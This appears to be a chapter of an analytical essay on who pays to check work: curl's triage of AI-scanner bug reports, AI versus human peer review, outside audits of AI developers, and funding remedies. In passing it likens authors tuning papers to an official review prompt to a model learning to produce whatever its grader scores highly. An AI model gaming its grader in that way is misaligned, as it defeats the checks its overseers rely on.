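
On 26 October 2026, curl began asking people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg concedes that this won't reduce the work for each report and will give attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. Users who never paid for review therefore face extra risk because there is too little of it.

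The project also limits each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI, so they must finish one change before offering a third. Ronacher describes a stricter rule at another project, Pi, which automatically closes pull requests from people it doesn't yet trust. A third project, OpenClaw, had more than 2,500 pull requests open in February 2026. A rule like Pi's protects reviewers' time, but it also turns away newcomers who might have become reviewers.

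Companies have started to pay for some of the searching. Anthropic scans free software for vulnerabilities at its own expense, and curl signed up. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the first email claimed 45 vulnerabilities, plus 23 ordinary bugs that the team hasn't yet analysed. The maintainers judged the 45 as follows:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
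| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| No bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these described the fault backwards, and the suggested fix would have created the very vulnerability it warned about.

Stenberg thinks the reports are high quality but classify far too many findings as vulnerabilities. The project had also recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability. Most of the findings led to useful repairs, and a few of the proposed fixes were almost right, but 11 bugs were still unfixed when he wrote, two weeks after the email arrived. If each finding took the 3.5 hours assumed above, the maintainers spent nearly $16,000 worth of time on them. Whoever pays for a search like this should also pay people to check the findings, because checking now costs more than searching.

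Stenberg wants companies that use curl in their products to buy support contracts, which would pay for more developers. He doesn't expect many to do so. A company that relies on curl gets the same fixes whether it pays or not.

### Unpaid peer review

Journals and conferences also depend on unpaid review. Researchers review each other's papers because universities expect it and because they need others to review theirs. This is harder to sustain when papers become easier to write. Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* have risen 42% since ChatGPT appeared, almost entirely because of manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text, according to Lamar Pierce's figures, quoted in the peer review newsletter Scalene. Editors reject most of these manuscripts without sending them to reviewers, but someone still has to look at each one first.

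Review also causes delay. Turner (2026) mentions in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that a paper he co-wrote, about using AI to relieve overburdened reviewers, had spent over six months in review, although he and his colleagues had returned their revision in less than a week.

#### AI reviews at conferences

At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. The AI reviews gave authors and editors more to consider but didn't replace any human reviewers.

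PCtipp's *KI beurteilt wissenschaftliche Arbeiten besser* describes another trial, in which a system built from five language models read reviews and suggested improvements to the reviewers, such as making a vague complaint specific. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, and they adopted more than 12,000 suggestions in all. The revised reviews were typically 80 words longer than those in a control group, and experts who didn't know which were which found them clearer and more informative. Better unpaid reviews are worth having, but this method asks for more work from volunteers, who are already in short supply.

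#### King and Worthington's comparison

King and Worthington (2026) make a much stronger claim in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, dated 22 October. They used papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to review drafts before authors submit them to journals. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. This makes the comparison a demanding one for AI, since most journals rely on tired volunteers.

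The study used 134 human reviews of 124 papers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and once with web access and instructions written for the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged the reviews without being told who had written them, and rated the AI review better overall in every pair. The AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones, and no invented sources.

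An AI judge might prefer AI writing, so the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. The judge still preferred the AI reviews. The researchers also asked three former journal editors to compare pairs of reviews, without telling them that AI had written one review in each pair. The editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments.

Those 30 judgments covered only ten pairs of reviews, each seen by all three editors. Even if all 30 had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 96%, and with only ten pairs it is less certain than that. The human evidence supports the view that AI reviews are often better than good paid ones, but it is too limited to show by how much or in which fields.

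Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the judges ranked the reviews without reading the papers, and so may have rewarded form over scholarship. This is a fair criticism of the overall rankings, but it applies less to the count of incorrect claims, for which the researchers compared the reviews with the manuscripts. They also used rewritten reviews to test whether the judge was responding to style, though Musgrave says they never tested this. It is harder to answer his point that a good reviewer may pick out the one problem that matters and ignore twenty smaller ones, while a scoring guide that covers every topic tends to favor the longer list.

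Earlier comparisons of human and AI reviews had conflicting results. In one that King and Worthington cite, which covered 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In another, two editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria. King and Worthington did not measure whether papers improved after their authors read the reviews, or whether the AI could help an editor decide what to publish.

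#### Moving the cost to authors

If AI can write a useful review cheaply, a journal could ask authors to pay for it. In one of the policies King and Worthington propose, the author runs the paper through the journal's official prompt, then submits the AI review with a letter answering its criticisms. The editor reads both, can order a second AI review using a private prompt, and recruits human reviewers only if necessary.

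This puts the cost on the person who gains most from publication. It also lets that person keep adjusting the paper until the official prompt produces no more criticisms, much as a model in training learns to produce whatever its grader scores highly. The private prompt is a sensible safeguard, but it works only while it stays private and differs enough from the official one.

Some of the harm would still fall on nobody in particular. According to Times Higher Education, King and Worthington themselves worry that AI prefers conventional ideas and could make science more uniform. An author who takes the AI's advice may get a better paper, while the loss of variety affects everyone a little. Bhardwaj, writing in Times Higher Education, asks whether the editor, the publisher or the vendor would be answerable for a decision that an AI review had shaped. The proposal leaves the decision with the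 editor, but an editor with 42% more submissions may not read the dossier very closely.

Journals could also pay human reviewers. Scalene's June 2026 issue cites more evidence that payment brings better and faster reviews. rapidPeer shows that a well-funded institution can do this, and Musgrave guesses that the price is hundreds to thousands of dollars a paper.

### Outside checks on AI developers

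When an AI developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities, it pays for the whole test, but much of the harm from a bad model would fall on people who aren't the developer's customers. The developer also has a reason to hire a tester who finds little wrong, so an outside check is useful only if the tester can report serious problems without risking future work.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers accept embedded evaluators, who come from outside organisations but work inside the company. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both promises are voluntary, so each company can decide what its evaluators see and whether they stay.

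Legislators in Illinois and California have also taken up outside checks, Illinois with SB 315 and California with a register of auditors. A register can help a developer find a qualified auditor, but it doesn't by itself stop the developer from picking the most lenient one. The effect of these measures depends heavily on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone checks the auditor's work. A developer should check the current text and status of both measures before planning around them.

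#### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these questions comes from factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to have their emissions audited each year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, they changed the arrangement in four ways:

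- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
- Other engineers visited some plants unannounced and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so the client appeared to comply. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ).

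The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Changing who pays might achieve little if nobody repeats the measurements. The plants also had a reason to care about honest reports, since the regulator could order a heavy polluter to close. An accurate report about an AI system would have less effect if nobody had the power to act on it.

AI audits are harder to check by repeating them than pollution readings are. An engineer who measures the same chimney can see at once whether the auditor's figure was plausible. If an auditor reads 300 of the outputs that the AI passed in the running example, and somebody repeats 5% of that work, those 15 outputs will contain about 0.05 errors on average. An auditor who read nothing and passed everything would therefore almost never be caught. To catch such an auditor, whoever runs the audit would have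 to plant known errors in the sample. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors who don't hope to work for the developer next year, and there may be few of them for AI.

### Ways to pay for the missing checks

There are several ways to get someone to pay for a check that the developer won't buy:

| Remedy | Who pays | Where it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The developer, after harm | Victims can't trace the harm, or the developer can't pay |
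| Insurance | The developer, through premiums | The insurer can't tell good review from bad |
| Pooled fund | All users or developers | People can benefit without contributing |
| Deposit | Whoever submits the work | Most submissions are valid but minor |
| Reward for errors found | The developer or a sponsor | False claims use up the checkers' time |

#### Liability and insurance

Liability raises the share of harm that the developer bears. If courts raised that share from a quarter to a half in the running example, having people read the passed outputs would cost the developer $281,205 a week and skipping this would cost $304,300, so the developer would pay for the check. This works only if victims find out that an AI output harmed them and can prove it, and if the developer has the money. A developer worth $10 million can cover at most a tenth of a $100 million loss.

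Making volunteers like curl's liable would probably lead them to stop giving their work away. Liability would make more sense for companies that sell products containing free software, since they earn money from it and can pay for review.

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to compete by guaranteeing the results of AI work and insuring against failure. An insurer has good reason to measure review quality because it pays for the errors that review misses. But ordinary liability insurance covers only what the developer would otherwise owe. In the example, adding people cuts the developer's expected losses from $150,000 a week to $45,000, so an insurer could reduce the premium by at most $105,000, which is less than the $186,905 the human check adds in costs. If the developer were liable for half the harm, the possible reduction would be $210,000, more than the cost of the check. Insurance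 can therefore strengthen liability but can't replace it, and it weakens the developer's incentive to review carefully if the premium doesn't depend on the quality of review.

#### Pooled funds

The people who would benefit could also pay for the check. Suppose the harm outside the company falls evenly on 1,000 users. Having people read the passed outputs saves each user $315 a week on average, and about $82 from each would cover the developer's extra cost, so every user would come out ahead. But each would save more by letting the other 999 pay, and relying on curl's support contracts has the same problem. A compulsory levy solves this, and Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat the means of verification as a public good. A fund that pays auditors directly, as in Gujarat, also removes the auditor's reason to please the developer.

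#### Deposits

A deposit discourages people from sending in work that isn't worth checking. With curl's average reward of about $1,150, someone whose report had a 5% chance of being real could expect about $57 for sending it. Requiring a deposit of a little over $60, lost whenever the report was wrong, would make such guesses unprofitable. A careful researcher with a 50% chance of being right would still expect to make about $545.

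Stenberg decided against charging reporters because international payments and disputes would create more work, and a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings. A deposit would also not have addressed the main problem by late 2026, when most reports to curl were accurate. The project would have had to refund most deposits or argue with reporters about whether a bug was serious enough. A cap on open submissions, such as curl's limit of two open pull requests, restrains accurate and inaccurate contributors alike without requiring anyone to handle money.

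#### Rewards for errors found

Rewarding outsiders for finding errors makes sense when they can see an output before it does much damage. Suppose the developer in the example offers $2,000 for each serious error that an outsider finds among the outputs the AI passed, and only one claim in twenty is right. At $20 a check, assessing twenty claims costs $400, so the developer pays $2,400 for each real error found. That is less than the $5,000 it loses from a missed error, and far less than the roughly $8,900 it would pay its own staff to find one by reading everything. Outsiders can't check a confidential report or a private payment, and they will look mainly for the kinds of error that are easiest to find.

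The $400 has to be budgeted from the start. At curl, checking was always the larger burden, and Elektroniktidningen reports that several of Stenberg's teammates did it in the evenings and on weekends.
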